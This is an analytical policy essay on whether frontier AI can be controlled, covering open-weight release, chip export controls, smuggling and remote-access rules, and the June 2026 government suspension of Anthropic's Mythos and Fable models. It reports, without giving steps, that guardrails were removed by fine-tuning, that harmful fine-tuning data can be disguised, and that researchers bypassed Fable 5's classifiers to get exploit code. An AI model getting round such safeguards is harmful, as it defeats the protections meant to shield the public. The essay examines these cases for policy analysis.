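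The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers to assess, before release, the whole range of versions that other people could make from their model, including the worst. OpenAI did something like this with gpt-oss by training a version to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions. It released the original model after concluding that the malicious version was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported such a test.

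### Hosted models and stolen ones

Hosting a model lets its developer withdraw it, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026, but doesn't make it safe. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites experiments from 2024 in which researchers used fine-tuning to remove the guardrails from both Llama-2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that customers could pay to fine-tune. It concludes that restricting weights doesn't fix the more fundamental weakness.

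I think this goes too far. OpenAI can inspect the data a customer uploads, close the account or stop offering fine-tuning, and the altered model then stops working because it exists only on OpenAI's servers. Inspection can fail, as Hossain and colleagues note, because people have found ways to disguise harmful data. But OpenAI can correct a mistake once somebody notices it, whereas Meta can do nothing about an altered copy of Llama-2.

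A developer could also choose an arrangement between hosting a model and publishing it, such as keeping part of the model on its own servers, tying it to particular secure chips, or publishing it in encrypted form and keeping the key. Any of these might preserve some ability to recall the model. Casper and colleagues see them mainly as stages on the way to open release and doubt that they are practical for large models. Existing encryption methods of this type can handle tens of millions of weights, but leading models have many thousands of times more. Attackers can also reconstruct small hidden parts of a model from the rest.

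Theft differs from publication because the developer didn't choose it. If the thief posts the weights online, the result is the same as an open release. But a foreign intelligence service has good reason to keep the weights to itself, and then the capability has spread to one more state rather than to every criminal. The thief also needs hardware to run the model, and doesn't get any filters the developer ran alongside it.

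The developer can act against theft in advance, and the model's size helps here too. A terabyte takes about nine days to send over a connection limited to ten megabits a second, so a company that restricts and monitors outgoing traffic has a fair chance of catching the theft. However, a thief might compress the file, or an employee might carry it out on a disk. Whether any company can hold out for years against a determined state depends on security budgets and staff vetting, and experiments on tamper resistance have no bearing on it. People who say "the weights will be stolen anyway" need evidence about what well-funded security could prevent, as well as evidence about current security.

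### How the three claims fare

The claim that recall is technically infeasible is correct for weights that a developer has openly published. There is no known way to retrieve or disable the copies, and hardware locks or encryption would have to be in place before release. Taking a model off the main download sites and commercial hosts can still make it harder to find, and a model becomes less important as better ones appear, but neither helps if the model can already do something catastrophic.

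**Durable safeguards.** A competent attacker can remove refusal training, and on present evidence a policy should assume that someone will. It is unsettled whether keeping knowledge out of a model during training is a lasting safeguard. The experiments so far used small models and cheap attacks, mostly with harmless subjects as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Nobody has yet built a safeguard that lasts, but these experiments don't show that it is impossible. If an independent team spent, say, a hundred thousand dollars attacking a large filtered model and failed, that would strengthen the case that lasting safeguards are possible.

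The claim that AI controls cannot work is too broad when applied to limits on running a released model. Hosts can refuse customers, and the largest models need hardware that few individuals own, so governments can still restrict mass use and use by legitimate firms. They can do much less about a small model or a patient offender with money, and the limits weaken as computing gets cheaper. How long they last depends largely on who can get chips.

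## Checking whether limits on chips and training can hold

If every developer kept its weights private, someone who wanted a dangerous model would have to train one. People who call AI uncontrollable often say that anyone will soon be able to train one. Whether they are right depends on how fast the cost of training falls and whether governments can keep chips from particular buyers in the meantime.

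### The adaptation buffer

In April 2025, Toner distinguished limits on the frontier from limits on a fixed capability, in response to people who wanted to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely. She expected a limit on a fixed capability to weaken every year because any given ability gets cheaper to match, whereas a limit on the frontier could last longer.

There is still an interval, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer, between the first model with a dangerous ability and the time when that ability becomes cheap. During it, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do, and they can warn power grid operators, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to make vaccines faster. Keeping new models private for a while lengthens the buffer, as does earlier warning, for instance from trials that measure how much a model helps people with steps towards a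 biological weapon. OpenAI had already reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had begun.

She admits that it may be too short, for example if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also does not extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to that.

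In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by looking at the number of developers. They cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least 4.6 million dollars' worth of computing in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A rule covering every model trained with that much compute would have applied to very few companies in 2020 and to dozens four years later. It might one day reach private citizens, which they call impractical and undesirable. They think a rule whose threshold rises with the frontier may remain feasible.

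### How long the price takes to fall

The GPT-3 figures imply that the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Costs fall because better algorithms need less computing for the same result and computing itself gets cheaper. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ widely. The lower ones, at around threefold a year, mostly come from measuring how much compute a model needs to reach a set score at predicting text. Estimates that compare whole models of similar ability reach sixteenfold or more, partly because they also include the effects of better training data and copying from stronger models.

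Suppose a capability costs 100 million dollars to train today, and the cost falls by a factor of r every year. The time until somebody with a smaller budget can afford it is

t = ln(C₀ / C₁) / ln(r)

where C₀ is today's cost and C₁ is the budget. The table gives t for a budget of 1 million dollars. It also uses the formula to show how much longer a buyer would have to wait if a control doubled the price of computing or left him with a tenth of the compute he could otherwise get.

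| Yearly fall in cost | From $100 million to $1 million | Extra wait if computing costs twice as much | Extra wait with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 3 months | 10 months |

A black market roughly doubles the price of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists one dealer whose chips were worth about 50 million dollars at the manufacturer's price and sold for 103 million in China. A control that only raises the price of chips therefore gains a few months, while one that sharply reduces the quantity can gain a year or two.

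For a criminal group with a million dollars, "soon" means roughly two to four years. A wealthy state can pay 100 million dollars today, so if anything holds it back, it is a shortage of chips or of people who know how to use them.

### What the sum leaves out

The sum covers only the computing for a successful training run. A developer also needs suitable data and engineers who know how to use it, and usually pays for many failed experiments. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, claimed to have trained a leading model for about 6 million dollars, but that figure left out the research before the final run. Rebuilding a model is therefore slower and more expensive than the table suggests, though these extra costs also fall as research is published and experienced staff change jobs.

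Running the model costs money as well. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, suspended new subscriptions in July 2026, shortly after releasing the model. In October it apologised for limiting customers' use of an update. Shortages like these hamper mass use more than occasional use, as they do with published models.

Distillation helps a developer catch up sooner, because copying a stronger model means it doesn't have to repeat all the research behind it. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that America's sixteenfold advantage in training compute would put its models about 13 months ahead if nobody distilled, and that distillation cuts this lead roughly in half, to 6.5 months. This is a rough inference from test scores and compute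 totals, and China's embassy rejects the accusation that Chinese developers copy American models in this way. If the estimate is even nearly right, limits on chips lose much of their effect when developers sell unlimited access to their best models. Export officers can't prevent distillation, but developers can respond by capping each customer's use and closing accounts that harvest answers in bulk.

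### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them.

Smugglers have evaded limits on chips on a large scale. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that they brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI estimated that the total smuggled by the end of 2025 was 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's computing power. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit of computing power.) It gave a 90 per cent chance that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

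The researchers used two methods. One added up the chips that indictments and press investigations reported as having left legitimate suppliers, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The other multiplied the number of dealers in China by what each seemed to sell. The range is so wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unseen, and the researchers assumed that investigators detect anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent of it. Prosecutors have yet to prove many of the allegations in court. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* offers a separate clue from customs records, noting that China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion dollars of server exports to China.

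The Institute for Progress gives a lower share for 2026, 22 per cent, but unlike Epoch, it includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad in China's total. Without the rented chips, the institute's figure rises to about 29 per cent, which is closer to Epoch's estimate.

The routes are fairly ordinary. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces restricted Nvidia chips through university purchases and resale across South-East Asia. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* describes an indictment in which an American officer visited a warehouse in December 2025 to check a company's servers and saw dummies with stickers peeled from the real ones. The company had allegedly sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China.

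Chips are small and valuable, so no government will stop every shipment, and that part of the failure is technical. But the scale of the smuggling is due more to how little anyone spent on stopping it. According to Mint, the United States had eight export-control officers worldwide in 2025, only one of them for South-East Asia. After Congress provided more money, the number was expected to reach twenty by the end of 2026. The failure of eight officers to police a trade worth billions of dollars is poor evidence that enforcement can't work.

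### Rented chips

Chinese companies also had the easier option of renting chips abroad. A laboratory in Beijing can send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on Nvidia chips there and download the result. The October 2023 rules barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rules didn't specify whether this covered renting.

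In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it did not replace it for eighteen months. Mint links that decision directly to the growth of renting.

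The Institute for Progress expected rented chips to supply about 24 per cent of China's computing power by the end of 2026 and 31 per cent a year later, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. About three-quarters of the rented capacity is in South-East Asia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the current share nearer a fifth, but estimates that rented clusters provide a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models, because they are larger than the clusters it builds with its own chips. In August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) described a US agency as only then mapping how Chinese companies rented chips remotely.

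Decisions in Washington caused this gap. The renting was apparently legal, so no one had to defeat a technical control. The Diffusion Rule isn't an example of a control that failed in practice either, because nobody ever enforced it. Its critics may have been right that it would have hurt allies and American sales, but that harm wouldn't show that the rule was unworkable.

### Chips that Washington agreed to sell

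Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with the earlier limits, and Chinese buyers legally imported almost 18 billion dollars' worth before the United States began requiring licences for it in April 2025. Smugglers then brought over a billion dollars' worth of AI chips into China in about three months, according to the Financial Times. The United States eased its restrictions on the H20 in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

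Much the same happened with the H200, a more powerful chip. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences to sell it to China. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, exporters had to show that American buyers wouldn't lose out, and Chinese buyers had to adopt compliance procedures and make the chips available for independent testing in the United States. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says the administration also charged a 25 per cent tariff. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Beijing then in effect blocked the imports to make its companies buy Chinese chips. A large number of H200s are said to be sitting in Hong Kong.

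This doesn't show whether a strict limit on the H200 would have held. Washington chose to loosen the limit while members of Congress were trying to restrict remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the two moves as mixed signals about what the United States wanted.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS finally acted on renting after a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American officials suspected of passing chips to China. Its rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know that the centre gives a company based in China more than a certain amount of computing power. The rule treats foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parents as Chinese, and also covers companies based in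 Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under American arms embargoes.

The limit is an "aggregate total processing performance" of 12,000,000. BIS essentially calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives roughly 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. BIS adds together the performance of data centres that share work, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting one training run between linked buildings.

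That is far below the hundreds of thousands of chips in the largest clusters, but it is still enough to train a useful model. Running for a year at 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s would perform about 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The limit should therefore hamper a Chinese company competing at the frontier much more than one that wants to reproduce an older capability.

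Other provisions target earlier ways of evading the controls. A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers after buying its chips needs permission for the change. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre won't answer questions about its customers, the exporter has to treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter files monthly reports. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

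The rule doesn't reach data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company renting in Virginia is unaffected, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. It also exempts systems used only to recommend products or content. Its legal basis is uncertain too. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that export rules didn't cover the sale of computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act to gain clearer powers, but Congress hasn't passed it. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rules prohibited such renting all along, a position that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) calls contestable. If a court struck the rule down, it would be because BIS lacked statutory authority, which Congress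 could grant.

Suppliers reacted within days. Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* cites reports that Nvidia paused server shipments to four South-East Asian countries and that sellers were refusing to supply cloud companies with any Chinese customers, which goes well beyond what the law requires. Tencent's president told analysts that training of its models would slow. However, middlemen may find capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan, and Mint reports industry worries that small operators with only Chinese customers will disappear from view and smuggle their chips into China.

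It is too early to know how much the rule will achieve. ChinaTalk's estimate of six months' extra lead depends on enforcement, which it considers uncertain since Donald Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after the scandal. In December, in *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group set out two courses for Washington, bargaining with China over the controls or enforcing them robustly, and considered something in between more likely.

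### Checking where chips are and what they do

All these rules depend on knowing where the chips are. Officials currently rely on sales records, customers' answers and occasional visits, and the dummy servers show that a visit can mislead them.

A chip could instead prove its own location. The manufacturer would build a secret key into each chip, and a trusted computer at a known place would send the chip a random number to sign with that key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the signed reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the computer. A cheat could delay the reply but not speed it up, so a chip in Shanghai couldn't pass for one in Kuala Lumpur, nearly 4,000 kilometres away. Somebody might still extract the key or disconnect the chip. Inspectors wouldn't know where a disconnected chip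 had gone, but they would know which warehouse to visit first.

Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already carry keys of this kind for other security purposes, so the basic method exists, although hardening it against a determined state will take work. The main thing missing is a requirement to use it. The Chip Security Act, which was moving through Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that chips stay in authorised places. American Action Forum lists it among several proposed laws on chips. Toner doubts that features built into chips could stop terrorists, but thinks they might help verify an agreement between the United States and China, after much more technical work.

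Detecting a large training run is harder, though finding the building is feasible. Epoch AI, a private research group, has estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But it isn't possible to tell from a building's size whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

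Inspectors could require a developer to save copies of the weights at intervals during training, together with the data used. The inspectors could then rerun a few randomly chosen stretches on their own chips to check that the results match. That would expose a false account of a declared run. It wouldn't find a run hidden at another site, so inspectors would also need a reliable count of chips. No two rival states have operated such a scheme, and it remains a research proposal. Verification is already a problem for the November rule, because its exemption for recommendation systems requires officials to know what a data centre does, and some of the Chinese companies renting in Malaysia build advanced models as well as running shops and video apps.

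### Whether the controls bind

David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, argues that scale matters increasingly in frontier AI, and cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output below 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and thinks it could drop to around 1 per cent by 2028 if China can't get foreign memory chips. American limits on chip-making equipment are a large part of the reason for the gap.

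Chinese laboratories also show signs of the shortage. Since mid-November DeepSeek has restricted its chatbot to free chips for training, and engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told reporters that a lack of computing power had repeatedly slowed their work over the past year. Popularity can also cause a shortage, so Moonshot's suspended subscriptions are weaker evidence than the engineers' accounts. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that six leading Chinese models bear traces of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese laboratories can only rent or smuggle. If so, those models succeeded partly because the controls leaked, and their success doesn't show that chips have stopped mattering.

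Chatham House interprets the same record differently, arguing that the controls were leaky but that the deeper problem is that Chinese developers learned to do more with less, as DeepSeek did by using memory better and using synthetic data. In written testimony to the House select committee on China, Chan lists limited access to compute as one reason China focuses on efficiency. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, likewise says that Chinese firms responded to export limits with their own innovations.

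Scarcity probably did push them towards efficiency, but having more chips is still an advantage, because American laboratories can adopt a published technique and apply it to sixteen times as much compute. The stronger worry is that chip controls make the whole field find cheaper methods faster. If so, they may lengthen America's lead over China while shortening the time before a criminal group can afford a model with a given dangerous capability. In the earlier example, if costs fell sixfold a year instead of threefold, the wait would drop from 4.2 years to 2.6. Nobody has measured whether the controls have had an effect of that size, and American companies spending billions on computing have their own reasons to economise.

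In a clearer test, DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips, people familiar with its work told reporters. If V5 matches the best American models, limits on Nvidia's sales will matter less for any single training run. Huawei planned to make only about 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, well short of demand, so the number of such runs would still depend on limits on chip-making equipment.

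## Checking whether governments lack the will

Many of the gaps in the chip controls result from decisions by the US government. People who look at that record often say that governments lack the will to control AI. They may mean any of four obstacles, each with its own evidence and remedy.

| Obstacle | Evidence that bears on it | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials don't wish to act | What they do when a decision will cost them something, more than what they tell reporters | An accident, an election, pressure from voters |
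| The government has no legal power | Statutes, an agency's past advice, court rulings | A new law |
| Nobody can enforce the rule | Staff numbers, the tests officials can run, the cases they catch | Money and recruitment |
| Officials fear that a rival won't follow | The rival's own rules and conduct | A verified agreement, or a control that works without the rival |

These obstacles look alike from outside because they all lead to inaction. But a minister who wants to ban a model and has no statute that allows it needs the legislature to pass one, while a minister who has the statute and doesn't use it needs a reason to use it. In June 2026 the American government cut off the users of a commercial AI model, a case that bears on every row.

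### The letter of 12 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Companies with early access warned that it could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes a series of reversals over the following months. Some officials wanted strict licensing, and Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, proposed reviewing models much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. After allies of Silicon Valley objected, the White House issued an executive order on 2 June that only invited developers to share models with the government before release. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the order explicitly disclaimed any mandatory licence.

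A week later Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests) to block dangerous uses. Researchers at Amazon then got round those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. The government learned of their report.

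At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says this included its own foreign employees. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it disobeyed, according to the Miami Herald. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer and kept its older models running.

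Two weeks later Lutnick relaxed the order. In a letter quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), he wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for some partners to use Mythos 5. The exemption covered foreign staff at those partners and at Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that allies abroad had by then lost some of their ability to defend themselves against cyberattacks.

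On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, to work with the government on standards for its present and future models, and to report malicious activity. It had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. Lutnick reserved the right to impose the requirement again.

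### What the shutdown proves about hosted models

A government can cut off worldwide access to a hosted model in a single evening. The Commerce Department did it with one letter to one company, and needed no new technology, treaty or inspectors. The claim that nobody can control access to AI therefore does not hold for hosted models whose developers answer to a government that is ready to give such an order. The arrangement of 26 June also showed that a developer can admit a list of named organisations and keep everyone else out.

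The government obtained compliance easily in this case. Fortune (2026) points out that Anthropic relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, so it had strong reasons to avoid a conflict with the government. A Chinese developer would have had much less reason to comply. An American developer that had already published its weights could have complied fully with the letter, but everyone who had downloaded the model would still have had it.

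Commerce also missed its target, because Lutnick wanted to stop only foreigners but stopped Americans as well. Banks and airlines check identities, so a developer could probably do so too if given more than ninety minutes. A determined spy would still find an American to use the system for them.

Whether the shutdown made anyone safer depends on whether the workaround exposed abilities that other models lacked, which is disputed. The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the workaround opened the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied that it exposed nothing special, and that every weaker model it tried on the same task produced the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. More than eighty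 security executives and experts signed an open letter that, in Spencer Fane's summary, called the threat overstated. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer, but it named the models it used, so others can test its claim. If Anthropic is right, the control worked perfectly as a control but made no one safer, because an attacker could have switched to another model the same evening.

Much of the criticism concerned how Commerce had acted. On 18 June two House members from each party sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other available models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them all against the same standard, and who would decide when access could return. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe an arbitrary process with unknown standards, in which good relations with the government may have counted as much as safety.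 The law firm Spencer Fane, which represented a customer that sued, complains that the 30 June letter sets no criteria for reimposing the licence and gives no right to a hearing or an appeal.

This may make the next control harder, but it doesn't make this one less feasible. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that a developer who finds a dangerous biological ability in its model will hesitate to tell officials who might respond with a ninety-minute deadline. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by statute.

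### Whether Commerce had the legal power

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security, but applying one to the use of an AI model was new.

American export law covers sending controlled technology abroad. It also covers "releasing" technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which counts as an export to that person's home country. But someone who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if the underlying technology is not transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the advice is still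 on the bureau's website.

Commerce's best reply is that a foreign rival could distil the model from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this by comparing the model with ordinary software. An engineer can reverse-engineer a finished program into something like its source code, yet the rules don't count giving the program to a foreigner in America as an export. The essay also points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner.

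No judge has decided who is right. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after the restrictions ended. The legal doubt made no difference in June, because Anthropic obeyed the order at once even though it disagreed with it. The doubt could matter a great deal if a company with less to lose goes to court. Congress could settle the question by statute at any time, so a claim that Washington "has no power" over hosted models is really a claim that Congress has not acted.

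### Whether officials could do it again

Officials acted in June after hearing about someone else's test. Leicht and Phillips-Robins call this "governance by streetlight", because officials respond to whatever they happen to notice, and whatever a developer conceals goes unregulated. They think the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, has the most AI expertise in the government, and that most other agencies sorely lack it. CAISI did examine both versions of Fable 5's safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. But Leicht and Phillips-Robins think neither the government nor private testers are ready to examine models at scale before release.

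Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its models, staff to work beside their testers, and a share of its computing power. This eases the shortage but leaves the testers dependent on the company whose models they test.

Mythos was also an easy case, because the makers of important software, such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, had a private version to find and fix flaws in their own products. A few weeks' head start may have been enough for them, but vaccines and protective equipment take far longer to prepare. This is a real weakness, but money and hiring can fix it.

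### What Washington and London have refused to do

In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Donald Trump rejected the proposal, saying that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). In a phone call broadcast at a technology conference that month, he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

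Congress did little more. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that consensus was hard to reach while the president opposed regulation. Britain has been just as slow. The government's 7 September update on AI policy listed no bill on frontier AI, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one.

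At the end of September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called morally binding. The companies promised internal controls to track what their models can do, teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to supervise the teams. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that they agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of the year and to convene the committee by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, and a company could publish its model weights without breaking any of these promises.

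This is good evidence that the administration does not want standing rules, but poor evidence that it won't act. The president disclaimed licensing on 2 June, and one of his cabinet secretaries imposed it on the 12th. OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The administration seems to prefer discretion to law, which will disappoint people who want predictable controls. But its actions also contradict the prediction that a Republican White House would never interfere with an American AI company.

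### Laws that already bind developers

Other legislatures have been willing to write rules. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. These developers must assess the risks, test the models against deliberate attack and report serious incidents. Under Article 93 the Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. This gives the European Union an explicit legal basis for the kind of step that Commerce improvised in June.

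Several American states have also passed laws, which Tam summarises in *United States*. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut's law is narrower and covers internal reporting and whistleblowers.

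These laws refute the broad claim that governments will not regulate AI, since developers and their lobbyists did not prevent them. They offer less support to someone who wants to stop a capability from spreading, because most of the duties are to test, publish and report, and a developer that does all three may usually go ahead. Officials could still use what they learn to impose stricter controls later.

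Congress could also weaken the state laws. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have barred states from adding new requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

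### What voters told pollsters

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of November 2026. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite an NBC exit poll and think voters gave the Democrats a mandate to deal with AI. In what is apparently the same poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

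The poll question joins two subjects, so a voter angry about her electricity bill and a voter afraid of an engineered virus would have given the same answer. It measures how much the subject mattered but not what the voter wanted done, so an AI enthusiast could also have called it crucial. An exit poll covers only people who voted, and neither summary gives a sample size beside the figure. Voters also passed more than forty local measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that many were thinking of data centres in their own county. The poll is decent evidence that politicians now have a reason to talk about AI, but it doesn't show whether the public wants limits on releasing models.

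### Fear that China will not follow

Trump told CBS in November that "China has no guardrails". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) replies that China has regulated AI for years. It made rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021, synthetic media in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and file its model with the internet regulator before offering it to the public, and more than 700 large models had been filed by the end of 2025. The paper also takes Beijing's resistance to the H200 as a sign that China isn't putting speed above everything else.

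They are right that Trump's remark is false as he put it, but the record does not fully dispel the fear behind it. The filing duty applies to services offered to the public and does not limit what a company may train in private. Refusing H200s also suits a government that is rushing to build its own chip industry. A cautious American official needs to know whether Beijing would hold back a dangerous model that gave it an advantage, and China's rules on chatbots and synthetic video don't show whether it would.

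The fear matters more for some controls than for others. A ban on training larger models would hand the lead to any country that ignored it. But keeping criminals away from a hosted American model doesn't require China's consent, and Commerce didn't ask for it in June. The shutdown did drive away customers. The day after it, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and advertised it as free of borders. Z.ai can hardly have built the model overnight, so the shutdown gave it a way to promote the model more than a reason to release it. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI.

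American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a regular dialogue, with the next round in November, and a channel for AI-related incidents. In November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made by AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both this account and the Chinese one, in which Xi called for AI to remain under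 human control.

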